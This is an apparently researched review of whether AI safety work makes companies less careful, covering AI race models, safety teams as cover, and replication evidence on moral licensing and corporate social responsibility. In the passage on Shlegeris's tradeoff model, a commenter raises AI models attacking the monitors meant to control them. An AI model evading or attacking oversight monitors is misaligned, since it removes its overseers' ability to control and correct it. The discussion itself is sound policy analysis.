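Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers, each choosing how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months. The chance of a catastrophe during that period is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the common limit. These figures describe a scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of the real risk. Several of the inputs come from a worked example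 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan holds each developer's safety effort fixed in the main analysis, so the developers can't become complacent about it. In one variation, every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. That benefit is small compared with the benefit of slowing down together. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model each developer gains as much as before from going faster.

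*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose research endangers all of them. When that danger is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. In Gan's summary of the results, low risk sustains perpetual racing, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models secrecy as a delay before rivals can observe a firm's internal progress. Neither model is about safety tools, but if a race stops because the risk is high, a tool that lowered the risk might restart it, which would be risk compensation by a whole industry.

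*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* describes something closer to crowding out. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed. Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but it may raise or lower the risk of disaster depending on the size of the market. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition need not cause haste. The advantage of being first can make firms deploy too early, but firms may also wait and let a rival find out what goes wrong.

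Few experiments have tested how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simplified race of at least five rounds without knowing when it would end. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

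The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to choose unsafe development right after their rival did. Players who were behind also chose it more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the fullest analysis, the effect of race position was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). The finding in the paper's title needs a new experiment designed to test it.

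The experiment studied competition, and nobody in it received a safety tool, but comparing the groups gives a rough idea of how people respond when a race becomes less dangerous. For players to have fully offset a fall in the maximum risk from 90% to 10%, the 90% group would have had to choose unsafe development in no more than a ninth of rounds, and they chose it frequently. Players in the less dangerous race were therefore safer overall, even if they took somewhat more chances. However, the players were not AI executives, and the setback hurt only themselves. AI systems are probably no substitute for human players, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models follow more extreme strategies than people in a race of this kind.

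### Safety teams as cover

Some people who worry about AI risk have for years made a less formal argument that safety teams make companies look responsible, whatever the quality of their research. A company accused of recklessness can point to its safety researchers. Talented engineers who would refuse to work for a reckless company may join one that seems responsible. Legislators may accept a voluntary framework instead of writing a stricter law.

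These three effects don't all support the claim that safety investment makes a company less careful. The claim may well hold if critics and regulators relax, because the company then loses a reason to be careful. But a company that recruits better engineers will build powerful models sooner, which may be bad for the world, and could still review each one as strictly as before.

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that solving some safety problems can leave less time to solve others. It calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and assumes that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while such problems remain open. Leaders may still deploy a system with obscure problems that they haven't noticed. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay deployment. The author concludes that work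 on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that researchers should try to make obscure problems visible instead.

Several readers replied that leaders are not waiting. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which the company's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages. Another thought competition would make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. In terms of the tradeoff model, these readers think companies are already near the performance boundary. If they are right, solving visible problems makes the world safer and speeds up deployment very little. The xAI contract also suggests that a company can sometimes do without cover, but one contract is weak evidence.

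Another reader distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. The usual answer to such arguments is that "good things are good". That is a sensible starting point and puts the burden of proof on those who expect a full offset, but it can't settle the matter, because a good safeguard raises total harm in the worked example when h = 2.5. The author also acknowledged a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that researchers may have to solve some of the visible problems first to gain the knowledge and skills they need for the obscure ones.

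### Developers who satisfy an audience

Whether a safety team serves as cover for risk-taking depends on why the company funds it. Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two kinds of developer in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Some trade safety off efficiently. They will give up only so much usefulness for safety, perhaps because a rival is close behind, but within that limit they choose the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Others adopt safety measures to satisfy an audience, such as their own staff, outside risk assessors, regulators or the public. They choose whatever satisfies that audience with the least loss of usefulness, which may have little to do with the real danger.

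Better safety tools benefit an efficient developer, though it may use part of the gain to move faster, as in the worked example. Even the full offset at h = 2 is efficient for the developer. People who share its values and its estimate of the risk would have made the same choice, but those who think it underestimates the risk, or who would suffer the harm without sharing in the profits, have good reason to object.

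The cover argument is strongest when a developer has to convince its staff and regulators that it is serious about safety. If a famous safety team is enough to convince them, any further precaution costs money without winning more approval, so the company may drop it. If the visible work is mostly what Shlegeris calls "safety theater", it also prevents very little harm, and even a small loss of care elsewhere could outweigh that benefit. Such a loss is most likely in work that staff and regulators can't see, such as the testing of models that a company uses only internally.

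Audiences can also become more demanding. A company that advertises its safety work invites people to check it, and its employees are well placed to do so. Shlegeris describes staff who bargain with their employer, for instance by threatening to quit. They can ask for the measures they think most effective and see whether the company carries them out. If management believes that its safety team would resign over a reckless launch, the team restrains the company rather than giving it cover.

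The usual defence of working inside these companies is that a few people there can introduce protections that require little sacrifice and that nobody else would introduce. Shlegeris still thinks this is reasonably likely to be an important way to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, but has less confidence in it than before and puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices for safety. Shlegeris also favours techniques that work even if a company isn't sincere about safety. One example is AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. Outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than a model's alignment. A commenter on Shlegeris's post was less hopeful, because models that are good at hacking may be able to attack the monitors meant to control them.

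The two sides disagree mainly about what a company would do without its safety staff. If it would launch at the same speed with fewer protections, as the insiders expect, their work is clearly worthwhile. If critics, recruits and regulators would have forced a company without safety staff to slow down, the protections have to be good enough to make up for that lost pressure. A monitor that is inexpensive to run and catches real attacks might well make up for it, but a team that mainly writes reassuring documents probably would not.

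## Laboratory experiments on moral licensing and their replication

Psychologists have tested moral licensing mostly on individuals. They get one group to do, recall or imagine something good, then compare that group's next decision with a control group's. Random assignment lets the experiments estimate both C(1) and C(0), which nobody can do for an AI company. The early experiments seemed to show a strong effect, but larger ones have mostly failed to find it.

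### The founding experiments

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the first moral licensing experiments in 2001. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) describes one in which participants chose a candidate for an imaginary job, and only some had the chance to choose a Black woman. Those who chose her were then more willing to prefer a White man for a second job. In other versions, people who had rejected openly prejudiced statements later expressed more discriminatory views about hiring.

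Monin and Miller thought the first choice gave people credentials as unprejudiced. But their experiment recorded only a preference, not whether people with credentials interpreted that preference more favorably. Ethan Meyers, who reviewed the plan for a later replication, therefore doubted that the experiment had tested credentials at all.

Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin (2009) had participants copy out nine flattering, unflattering or neutral words and then use them in a short story about themselves. The researchers then asked for a small donation to charity, and people who had written about their good traits offered less. In another of their experiments, participants imagined managing a factory in an industry that had agreed to run filters against toxic gases 60% of the time. Running the filters cost each factory money, and participants said how much they would run theirs.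 This is the closest of the early experiments to a company's decision about safety, but it had only 14 to 17 people in each group, according to *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014).

Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong (2010) sent participants to a simulated online shop that sold either green or conventional products. Afterwards, those who had bought green products shared less money with another person. In another experiment with 81 people, green shoppers also lied more about their performance on a task and took more money than they had earned. This suggested that a good deed in one area of life could license dishonesty in an unrelated one.

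### Effect sizes and publication bias

These experiments measured donations, filter settings and job preferences, so researchers need a common scale to compare them. They usually use Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If control participants ran the factory filters 60% of the time on average, licensed participants ran them 54% of the time, and the standard deviation was 20 percentage points, d would be 0.3. Hedges' g is the same measure corrected for small samples. Below, positive values mean licensing and negative values mean consistency.

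The following table shows what some values of d mean in practice. It assumes two equal groups, normally distributed behaviour and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| d | Chance that a random licensed person behaves worse than a random control | Participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 73% | about 45 |
| 0.31 | 59% | about 330 |
| 0.18 | 55% | about 970 |
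| 0.15 | 54% | about 1,400 |

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of d = 0.31. The effect is modest but could matter in a company that makes thousands of decisions. The studies averaged about 80 participants, far too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. Published studies also found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that the estimate is too high.

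Publication bias means that studies with significant results are more likely to be published. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.15 and many teams run experiments with 15 people in each group. A difference then has to reach about d = 0.75 to be significant, so every team that finds significant licensing overestimates it at least fivefold. If only those teams publish, the average of their results will look precise but will also be at least five times too large.

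Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to remove this distortion. They first corrected the data from a 2017 meta-analysis that had found an average effect size of 0.32. For example, the meta-analysis had recorded one of Mazar and Zhong's effects as both 3.2 and 3.5 when it was about 0.53, because the original paper had labelled standard errors as standard deviations. After the corrections, 76 independent effects remained, averaging 0.27.

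They then adjusted for publication bias in two ways. PET-PEESE checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, and extrapolates the trend to a perfectly precise study. It gave an effect of −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.16). A selection model estimates how much less likely a study is to be published if its result is not significant. It gave 0.18 (0.06 to 0.29). The intervals overlap between 0.06 and 0.16, so a very small effect is compatible with both.

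Kuper and Bott suspected that even 0.18 was too high. Their selection model assumed that a result had to pass the usual significance threshold to have a better chance of publication, but researchers in this field sometimes count results that narrowly miss it as support. With a looser threshold, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or less. They tried this only after seeing that their two methods disagreed, so it is weaker evidence than the main analysis.

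Rotella and colleagues collected many unpublished experiments and found a more direct sign of publication bias. Before any statistical correction, the average effect was 0.26 in published work and 0.02 in unpublished work.

### Repeating the famous studies

Corrections for publication bias depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. Repeating an experiment with more people, and reporting the result whatever it is, avoids the need for those assumptions.

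*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three new versions of Sachdeva's experiments. The first two used 105 and 150 Dutch students, and the third used 940 Americans online. None showed a licensing effect. When the researchers pooled their results with those of the two original experiments, the effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35. Around half of the participants had not followed the writing instructions. Some wrote about another person, and others wrote that they were *not* caring or compassionate. Excluding these participants did not produce a licensing effect.

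The prejudice experiments did somewhat better at first. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) compares Monin and Miller's original effect of 0.87 with the result of Many Labs 3, a project in which many research groups repeated the same experiments. It found licensing among 3,134 participants, but the effect was only 0.15.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, then repeated the experiment with the two hiring decisions. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data, so a disappointing result could not stop publication. Among 932 Americans recruited online, the effect on preferences between ethnic groups was 0.02 to 0.08, depending on which participants the researchers included. For preferences between men and women, it was −0.38 to −0.50. People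 given a chance to choose a disadvantaged candidate became less inclined to favour men, which is the opposite of licensing. Attitudes to ethnicity and gender have changed since 2001, which could explain some of the difference from the original results.

Mazar and Zhong's finding also failed to replicate when Jan Urban and colleagues tested it with 1,274 participants. They found no evidence that buying green products leads people to cheat. Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay (2020) failed to replicate a different study, finding that people who recalled a good deed gave more to charity than people who recalled something neutral. The study they were replicating had compared people who recalled good deeds with people who recalled bad ones. That design can't distinguish licensing from guilt, since people who recall a bad deed may give more to make up for it.

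### An audit of randomly chosen studies

Failures to replicate famous studies could make a field look worse than it is, because researchers may choose to repeat studies they already doubt. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues avoided this bias in their 2024 presentation *Moral Licensing* by choosing studies at random.

The team began with 224 articles from the 2015 meta-analysis, a review by Mullen and Monin, and later work that cited the meta-analysis. Two people checked each article for experiments meant to induce licensing that could be run online. About 110 studies in 53 papers qualified. The team put the papers in random order and assigned them to doctoral students in a seminar on open science, picking one study at random if a paper contained several.

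Each student repeated one study, and a second student checked the survey and the analysis. The students asked the original researchers for any materials that were not public, registered their methods in advance, and recruited 2.5 times as many participants as the original study had. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed this multiple in 2015. If there is no real effect, a replication of this size can usually show that any effect is too small for the original study to have had much chance of detecting it.

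The team left one replication out of its totals because the meaning of the study's materials had changed over time. It counted some others as two findings each, because the original researchers had expected licensing under one condition and not under another. This gave 25 findings.

Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings and 8% of the replications. Consistency appeared in 4% of the originals and 20% of the replications, and the share with no significant effect rose from 24% to 72%. The 8% is two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. In the clearer one, people who earned money through a platform with social aims then reported less of their taxable income. In the marginal one, from a study by Greene and Low, people who recalled helping someone became more dishonest.

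Only five findings led to the same statistical conclusion when replicated, and in three of those neither the original study nor the replication found a significant effect. The replications produced smaller effects in 80% of cases. The original studies had low statistical power. The median study had a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, and an 11% chance of detecting one as large as the replication found.

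A replication can miss a real effect, so a rough calculation helps show how much these results rule out. If a typical original study had 80 participants, its replication would have 200. With a true effect of 0.31 in every study, each replication would have a 59% chance of finding it, and about 15 of the 25 should have succeeded. With a true effect of 0.18, about six should have succeeded, but at most two did. The actual studies varied in size and design, but the average effect in experiments like these seems very unlikely to be near 0.31. An effect of 0.05 or 0.1 would be compatible with the audit.

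The consistency results are harder to dismiss as chance. If good deeds had no effect, about one replication in 40 would show significant consistency by accident, and the audit found five in 25. All five concerned environmental behaviour or charitable giving, and two came from the same paper, so they don't establish consistency as a general rule. But predicting consistency would have worked better in this audit than predicting licensing.

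Donnelly and colleagues say their results could mean that many of the original findings were false positives, or that the effects exist but are much smaller than people thought. They also acknowledge that a random sample includes weak studies along with strong ones, so a defender of moral licensing could reasonably look only at the best original experiments. The most important limitation is that every replication took place online.

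### When other people are watching

Online experiments may be poorly suited to detecting moral licensing if it depends on reputation. Someone who has just shown other people that they are good can behave slightly worse without losing their respect, but a participant alone at a computer has nobody to impress. On this view, licensing disappeared because psychologists moved their experiments from the laboratory to the internet, not because the early results were wrong.

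Rotella and colleagues tested this idea with the 115 experiments they had collected. Two trained coders rated how closely anyone had watched the participants. They classified people who were alone, online or in a laboratory, as unobserved, and put people in a shared room, such as a classroom, in a middle category. They used "explicit observation" only if participants answered directly to the experimenter or knew that someone would see their answers.

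| Observation | Effects | Participants | g before correction | g after correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An effect of 0.51 would be large enough to matter in a workplace, but this estimate comes from only 546 people, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The data were about nine times as likely if licensing exists under observation as if it doesn't. When the researchers varied their statistical assumptions in six ways, five versions still favoured licensing, and the estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.47. There is little sign of licensing among unobserved participants. The paper's results table gives odds of about nine to one against an effect in this group, while the text gives odds of less than three to one.

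The finding also comes from comparing different experiments, and nobody randomly assigned which of the 115 would have an observer. Experiments with an experimenter in the room may differ from the rest in their age, their tasks or how carefully they were run, and any of these differences could produce a larger effect. Observation still predicted larger effects after the researchers adjusted for whether a study was online and whether it was published, but such adjustments can't do very much with only eleven effects from observed participants. The experiments with an observer were also small, with about 50 people for each effect, and publication bias distorts small experiments most.

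Some experiments have varied publicity directly. Ferguson and colleagues cite one in which licensing depended on whether the good act was public, and another, by Greene and Low, in which it depended on whether the later act was public. A large registered experiment that randomly assigned people to be watched or unwatched would be much more convincing than another meta-analysis.

If the finding holds up, it is awkward for AI companies because they do so much of their safety work in public. A developer that publishes a safety framework and announces its safety spending gains much more of a reputation that it could later draw on than one that quietly runs the same tests. Publicity would then be the part of safety investment most likely to license carelessness, though it also lets outsiders check what the company does.

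This reasoning depends on who sees the later decision. Rotella and colleagues still found a larger effect under observation when they left out experiments in which observation changed between the good deed and the next choice. Their evidence therefore applies to people who are observed both times. An AI company's framework is public, but outsiders seldom know how carefully a reviewer examined a doubtful test result. A good public reputation gives little extra protection to a decision the public will never hear about. If licensing works through reputation, it should appear in decisions that an audience can see and might excuse, such as an openly short testing period. Within the company, the audience could be colleagues, who often know both what a manager has done for safety and what the manager is now asking them to approve.

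Audiences seem willing to excuse people in this way. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes research in which employees tolerated a supervisor's abuse more readily if the supervisor had previously behaved well. It also notes that psychologists have studied this kind of licensing much less than the kind people grant themselves.

### From one person to a company

Besides observation, the kind of behaviour that researchers measure seems to matter. Ferguson and colleagues analysed 217 effects of good deeds on later behaviour, many from studies that had not set out to find licensing. They found reliable licensing only when the later behaviour was bad, such as cheating (g = 0.25). When it was good, such as donating, people did not reliably do less of it. People who had agreed to a small request for help were more likely to agree to a larger one afterwards, which is the opposite of licensing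 (g = −0.44).

The audit shows a similar division. Both of its licensing findings concerned dishonesty or other immoral acts, and all five of its consistency findings concerned charity or the environment. With only seven findings, this could be a coincidence, and Urban's participants did not cheat more after buying green products. But if the division is real, the risk of licensing at an AI company depends on the type of decision. Leaving an embarrassing result out of a report is a bad act of the kind that licensing might encourage. Running fewer voluntary tests looks more like doing less of a good thing, and the experiments give little reason to expect a past good deed to cause that.

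The type of good deed may matter too. In Rotella and colleagues' uncorrected figures, the average effect was 0.01 for writing exercises like Sachdeva's, 0.26 for doing something good, and 0.53 for stating an intention to do good, though the last figure comes from only five results. If larger experiments confirmed that figure, it would be relevant to companies that publish plans for future safety work.

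The experiments do not show whether licensing works through credits or credentials. Merritt and colleagues expected credentials to work best when both acts belong to the same domain. Rotella and colleagues found no significant difference between effects within one domain (0.17) and across domains (0.23). Xiao and colleagues also found no evidence that credentials from another domain were less effective, though they found no consistent licensing effect for the domain to influence. These results do not justify assuming that a safety team's good work licenses only decisions about safety.

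A larger gap is that in nearly all these experiments, the person who did the good deed also made the next choice. At an AI company, safety researchers do most of the visible safety work, while product managers and executives make most of the decisions that might become less careful. Kuper and Bott removed four experiments on licensing through other people's good deeds from their data because these did not test licensing in the traditional sense. Their corrected estimates therefore don't apply to a product manager who feels licensed by the safety team's work.

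The experiments also usually lasted one session and involved a single good deed, while a safety team is present every day. Staff might feel licensed each time the team achieves something, or they might stop noticing the team. Participants mostly decided alone, whereas a launch usually needs several people's approval. One cautious reviewer could undo the effect of a colleague's complacency, but a group that shares credit for the company's safety record might feel licensed more easily than any member would alone. Experiments with paid workers are somewhat closer to these conditions, and data on firms are closer still, but the experiments on individuals do not establish whether one group's good work makes another group in the same organisation less careful.

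## Workplace experiments: responsible employers, disclosure and visible safeguards

In several workplace experiments, the employer does a good deed and the workers then decide how honestly to do their jobs. This resembles the situation in an AI company more than most licensing experiments do, because product staff know about a safety team they don't belong to. But most of these workers were doing short jobs on online platforms, and the researchers measured cheating or donations rather than how careful workers were about safety.

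### An employer's good deeds and its workers' honesty

For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people to transcribe German texts, some deliberately blurred. The workers did not know they were taking part in research. They received part of their pay in advance, which made cheating tempting. They could leave with the advance or falsely report that an image was unreadable. When the employer announced that it was donating to UNICEF's education programmes, 24% more workers shirked. This is a relative increase, so if 20 in 100 workers would have shirked without the announcement, about 25 would with it.

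The 2017 version of the paper by List and Momeni reported a 20% increase among more than 3,000 workers. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* adds that the average amount of cheating per worker rose by 11%, but the quality of the work did not change significantly. It also describes a second experiment, in which List and Momeni cut wages and gave the money to charity. Cheating rose by 25% when 5% of the wage went to charity, and by 53% when 29% did. More charity seems to have led to more cheating, but workers who lose pay have another reason to cheat.

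Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (2018). They hired 697 online workers to make five market research calls for a fictional eyewear company. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers and let every call go to voicemail, so they knew which reports were false. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold, and others read about a buy-one-get-one-free offer. About 45% of workers reported five completed calls without attempting any.

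When the company used only one of the two measures, having a charitable mission reduced falsely reported calls by 0.65 per worker and having workers sign an honour code reduced them by 0.54, compared with an overall average of 2.5. Averaged over workers with and without the honour code, the charitable mission reduced false reports by 0.37 per worker, or about 15%. Neither measure stopped workers from inventing survey answers to claim a 25-cent bonus, a more blatant lie.

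Burbano and Chiles (2022) then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*. They had 3,907 workers copy information into contact forms on five websites that the researchers again secretly owned. Some workers read that the employer valued honesty and fairness, and others that it gave 5% of its profits to help the community and the environment. Either message reduced the share of workers who skipped at least one form by about three percentage points, from roughly 20%. In the full sample, however, this effect was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how long each worker took. Because workers who skip forms finish sooner, adjusting for time could have distorted the result.

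### Why the results conflict

Burbano and Chiles think the wording of the charity message explains the conflicting results. One version of List and Momeni's message said the donation was made "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". They report that shirking rose significantly only when the message included those words, which could lead workers to see the donation as partly their own good deed. In the other two experiments, the good deed was clearly the company's. On this account, people feel licensed to cheat by good deeds they regard as their own, but feel worse about cheating an employer that does good.

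Two further findings by the same researchers give this account some support. In 2018 they surveyed about 200 full-time American employees, who imagined doing the calling job. Those who imagined working for the charitable company were no more likely to feel that they themselves were doing good. In the 2022 experiment, workers who reported volunteering or donating more were three percentage points more likely to skip forms and four points more likely to claim bonuses falsely. They might have exaggerated their charity work to feel better about cheating, but many gave similar answers four months later to what seemed to be a different employer. People who lie to employers may also lie about their generosity, though, so this is weak evidence for licensing.

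The explanation is plausible but unproven. One effect can be statistically significant and another not, even if the two are nearly the same size. In the earlier version of List and Momeni's paper, the number of cheaters rose by 30% with the personal wording and by 20% across all the charity messages, which is not a large difference. The experiments also differed in their tasks, their kinds of charity and whether workers received money in advance.

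Grieder, Kistler and Schmitz (2023), in *The Hidden Benefits of CSR*, copied much of List and Momeni's design but measured donations instead of cheating. Workers looked up phone numbers for a set fee. After they had finished, some of them learned that the employer was giving 10% or 40% of its wage bill to the World Wildlife Fund. Everyone then received an extra dollar and could give any part of it to the same charity. Workers who knew about the employer's donation gave an average of 26 cents, 24.5% more than the 21 cents given by the others. The employer's larger donation had no more effect than the smaller one. In a second experiment, workers were just as generous to a charity that the employer did not support, so the employer's example seems to have encouraged giving in general.

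Another group in the first experiment learned that their own work had helped a project to save energy. This message was personal, like List and Momeni's, and these workers found the job more meaningful. If feeling responsible for a good deed licensed selfishness, they should have given less. They gave 17% more, though this could have been chance. This is only weak evidence against the wording explanation, because Ferguson and colleagues found reliable licensing only when the later behaviour was bad, and keeping a dollar isn't bad in the way that cheating is.

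Staff at an AI company might hear either kind of message. A product manager who thinks "this company has a good safety team" is like the workers in Burbano and Chiles's experiments. One who thinks "we are the people making AI safe" takes some credit for other people's work, as List and Momeni's workers could when their employer donated on their behalf. List and Momeni's experiment, which found licensing, therefore seems more relevant to a company whose staff see safety as their own mission.

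*Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?* reports two field studies and an experiment on how much employees help others, inside and outside work. Working for a responsible organisation was associated with more helpfulness among employees who found their work meaningful, and with less among those who didn't. People with a mission tend to find their work meaningful, so if care over safety follows the same pattern, committed staff at a safety-minded company would become more careful, and the risk would come from people who work there mainly for the pay.

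Staff may also doubt the company's sincerity. In Burbano and Chiles's survey, people who read about the charitable company but did not think it was doing good were more willing to misreport calls. They gave their opinion of the company after saying whether they would lie, so some may have criticised it to justify themselves. Chicago Booth describes research by Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier in which workers were more impressed by companies that simply donated than by companies that donated after market research had shown a business benefit. Staff who think their company's safety team exists for publicity might take less care out of cynicism rather than moral licensing.

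Burbano and Chiles, like Grieder and colleagues, revealed the employer's good deeds only after workers had accepted the job. This isolates the effect on behaviour, but in practice a good reputation can also benefit a company by changing who applies. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and List set up a data-collection company and told some potential applicants that the work would help underprivileged children. According to Chicago Booth, this attracted 26% more interest, and the people who took those jobs worked faster and for longer. An AI company with a well-known safety team might similarly attract more conscientious engineers. The company could then be more careful overall even if each engineer became slightly less careful after joining.

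### When workers know that someone may check

A safety team expresses a company's values, but it also checks other people's work. The 2022 experiment tested both, because half the workers also read that the employer would review a random 5% of jobs for quality. The table shows the share of workers who cheated in each group, before statistical adjustment.

| Type of cheating | Warning of checks? | No values message | Ethics message | Social and environmental message |
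|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped at least one form | No | 22.0% | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Skipped at least one form | Yes | 19.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| Claimed a false bonus | No | 10.7% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Claimed a false bonus | Yes | 6.9% | 7.3% | 6.0% |

The warning reduced false bonus claims by more than a third among workers who saw no values message. Among workers who had seen the warning, a values message made little difference. Burbano and Chiles suggest that the warning made workers feel less trusted and therefore less inclined to share the employer's values. Of the workers who saw the warning, 72% agreed that the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78% of those who did not see it. The researchers also acknowledge a simpler possibility, that the warning and the messages deter the same people, so adding the second measure has less effect. In either case, workers who saw both cheated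 no more than those who saw neither.

This is some evidence against the idea that people take less care when they know someone will check their work later. But the reviewers in this experiment might have caught cheats and refused to pay them, and they did not offer to correct mistakes. An AI company's safety team may correct mistakes, which would give a product team a reason to take less care that these workers did not have. Checks seem more likely to keep people careful if a failed review has consequences for the team that submitted the work.

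### Disclosure and biased advice

AI companies publish safety frameworks and system cards partly so that outsiders can judge the risks. Research on conflicts of interest suggests that disclosure can make the people who disclose behave worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers whose interests differed from those of the people they advised.

Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* describes an experiment with 146 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some acted as advisers and examined six jars containing between $10.01 and $27.06. The others saw each jar for ten seconds, read an adviser's estimate and then guessed the amount themselves. Guessers earned more for being accurate, but advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict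 than when it stayed hidden, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough.

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe two motives that could explain this. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect people to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel that people who have been warned can look after themselves.

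The effect on advisers has held up in at least one replication. Sunita Sah repeated a later experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and reported in 2019 that advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. Disclosure again had little or no effect on the people who received the advice. Most individual licensing experiments have a weaker replication record.

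Other experiments conflict with these findings, especially on licensing. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* measured how advisers expected people to respond, so it could separate strategic reactions from moral ones. Advisers expected no drastic response, and disclosure did not make them find deception more acceptable. Disclosure can also improve advice if advisers can avoid the conflict. Medical Xpress (2014) describes experiments in which advisers chose how they would be paid. Those who had to disclose their choice gave less biased advice, because disclosure encouraged them to reject the conflicted payment. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect in a study with 248 participants.

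Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favouring disclosure are often unrealistic. They say disclosure works best when the experiment makes it unusually clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor may be biased without intending to deceive anyone. Cain is not a neutral judge, having helped to discover disclosure's harmful effect, but the objection applies well to AI companies, where people who interpret a doubtful test result favourably may sincerely believe they are right.

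Evidence from disclosure laws is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises studies of American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic versions. A federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Another study found that state laws requiring public disclosure reduced payments to doctors who accepted less than $100 and increased payments to those who accepted more. Publicity may therefore have discouraged doctors with minor conflicts of interest but done little to restrain those with major ones.

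A system card mostly discloses a model's faults, whereas the advisers disclosed their own motives. The closest parallel would be a release team that publishes a worrying test result and then feels less obliged to fix the problem because users know about it. Strategic exaggeration is also possible if a company expects sceptical readers and overstates its safeguards to offset their doubts. The experiments suggest that it helps to remove the conflict of interest as well as disclose it. An AI company will always have a financial interest in its models, but it can let outsiders without one write part of the assessment.

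### How visible structures affect outside scrutiny

A safety team may also affect how outsiders judge the company. In experiments that Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues published in 2013, people took discrimination complaints against a company less seriously when they learned that it had a diversity structure, such as a diversity policy or training programme. The structure was not evidence that the complaint was false. By analogy, a journalist or regulator who has read an AI company's safety framework might be slower to believe an employee who says that managers rushed a test. This would matter because outsiders depend heavily on employees to learn what happens inside these companies.

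The finding fits the earlier research, in which observers excused a person with a good record unless the offence was blatant and in the same domain. Discrimination is what a diversity structure is meant to prevent, but the facts of a discrimination complaint are usually disputed. The same is true of most complaints about rushed safety testing.

Officials may be similarly lenient. In *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hong and Liskovich (2015) examined cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law against bribing foreign officials. More socially responsible firms paid about $2 million less in fines, although social responsibility was unrelated to the characteristics of the bribes or to how far firms cooperated. Hong and Liskovich conclude that a halo effect probably influenced prosecutors, meaning that a good general impression of a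 firm affected how they judged its bribery. The study was observational, so an unmeasured difference between firms, such as better lawyers, could also have contributed.

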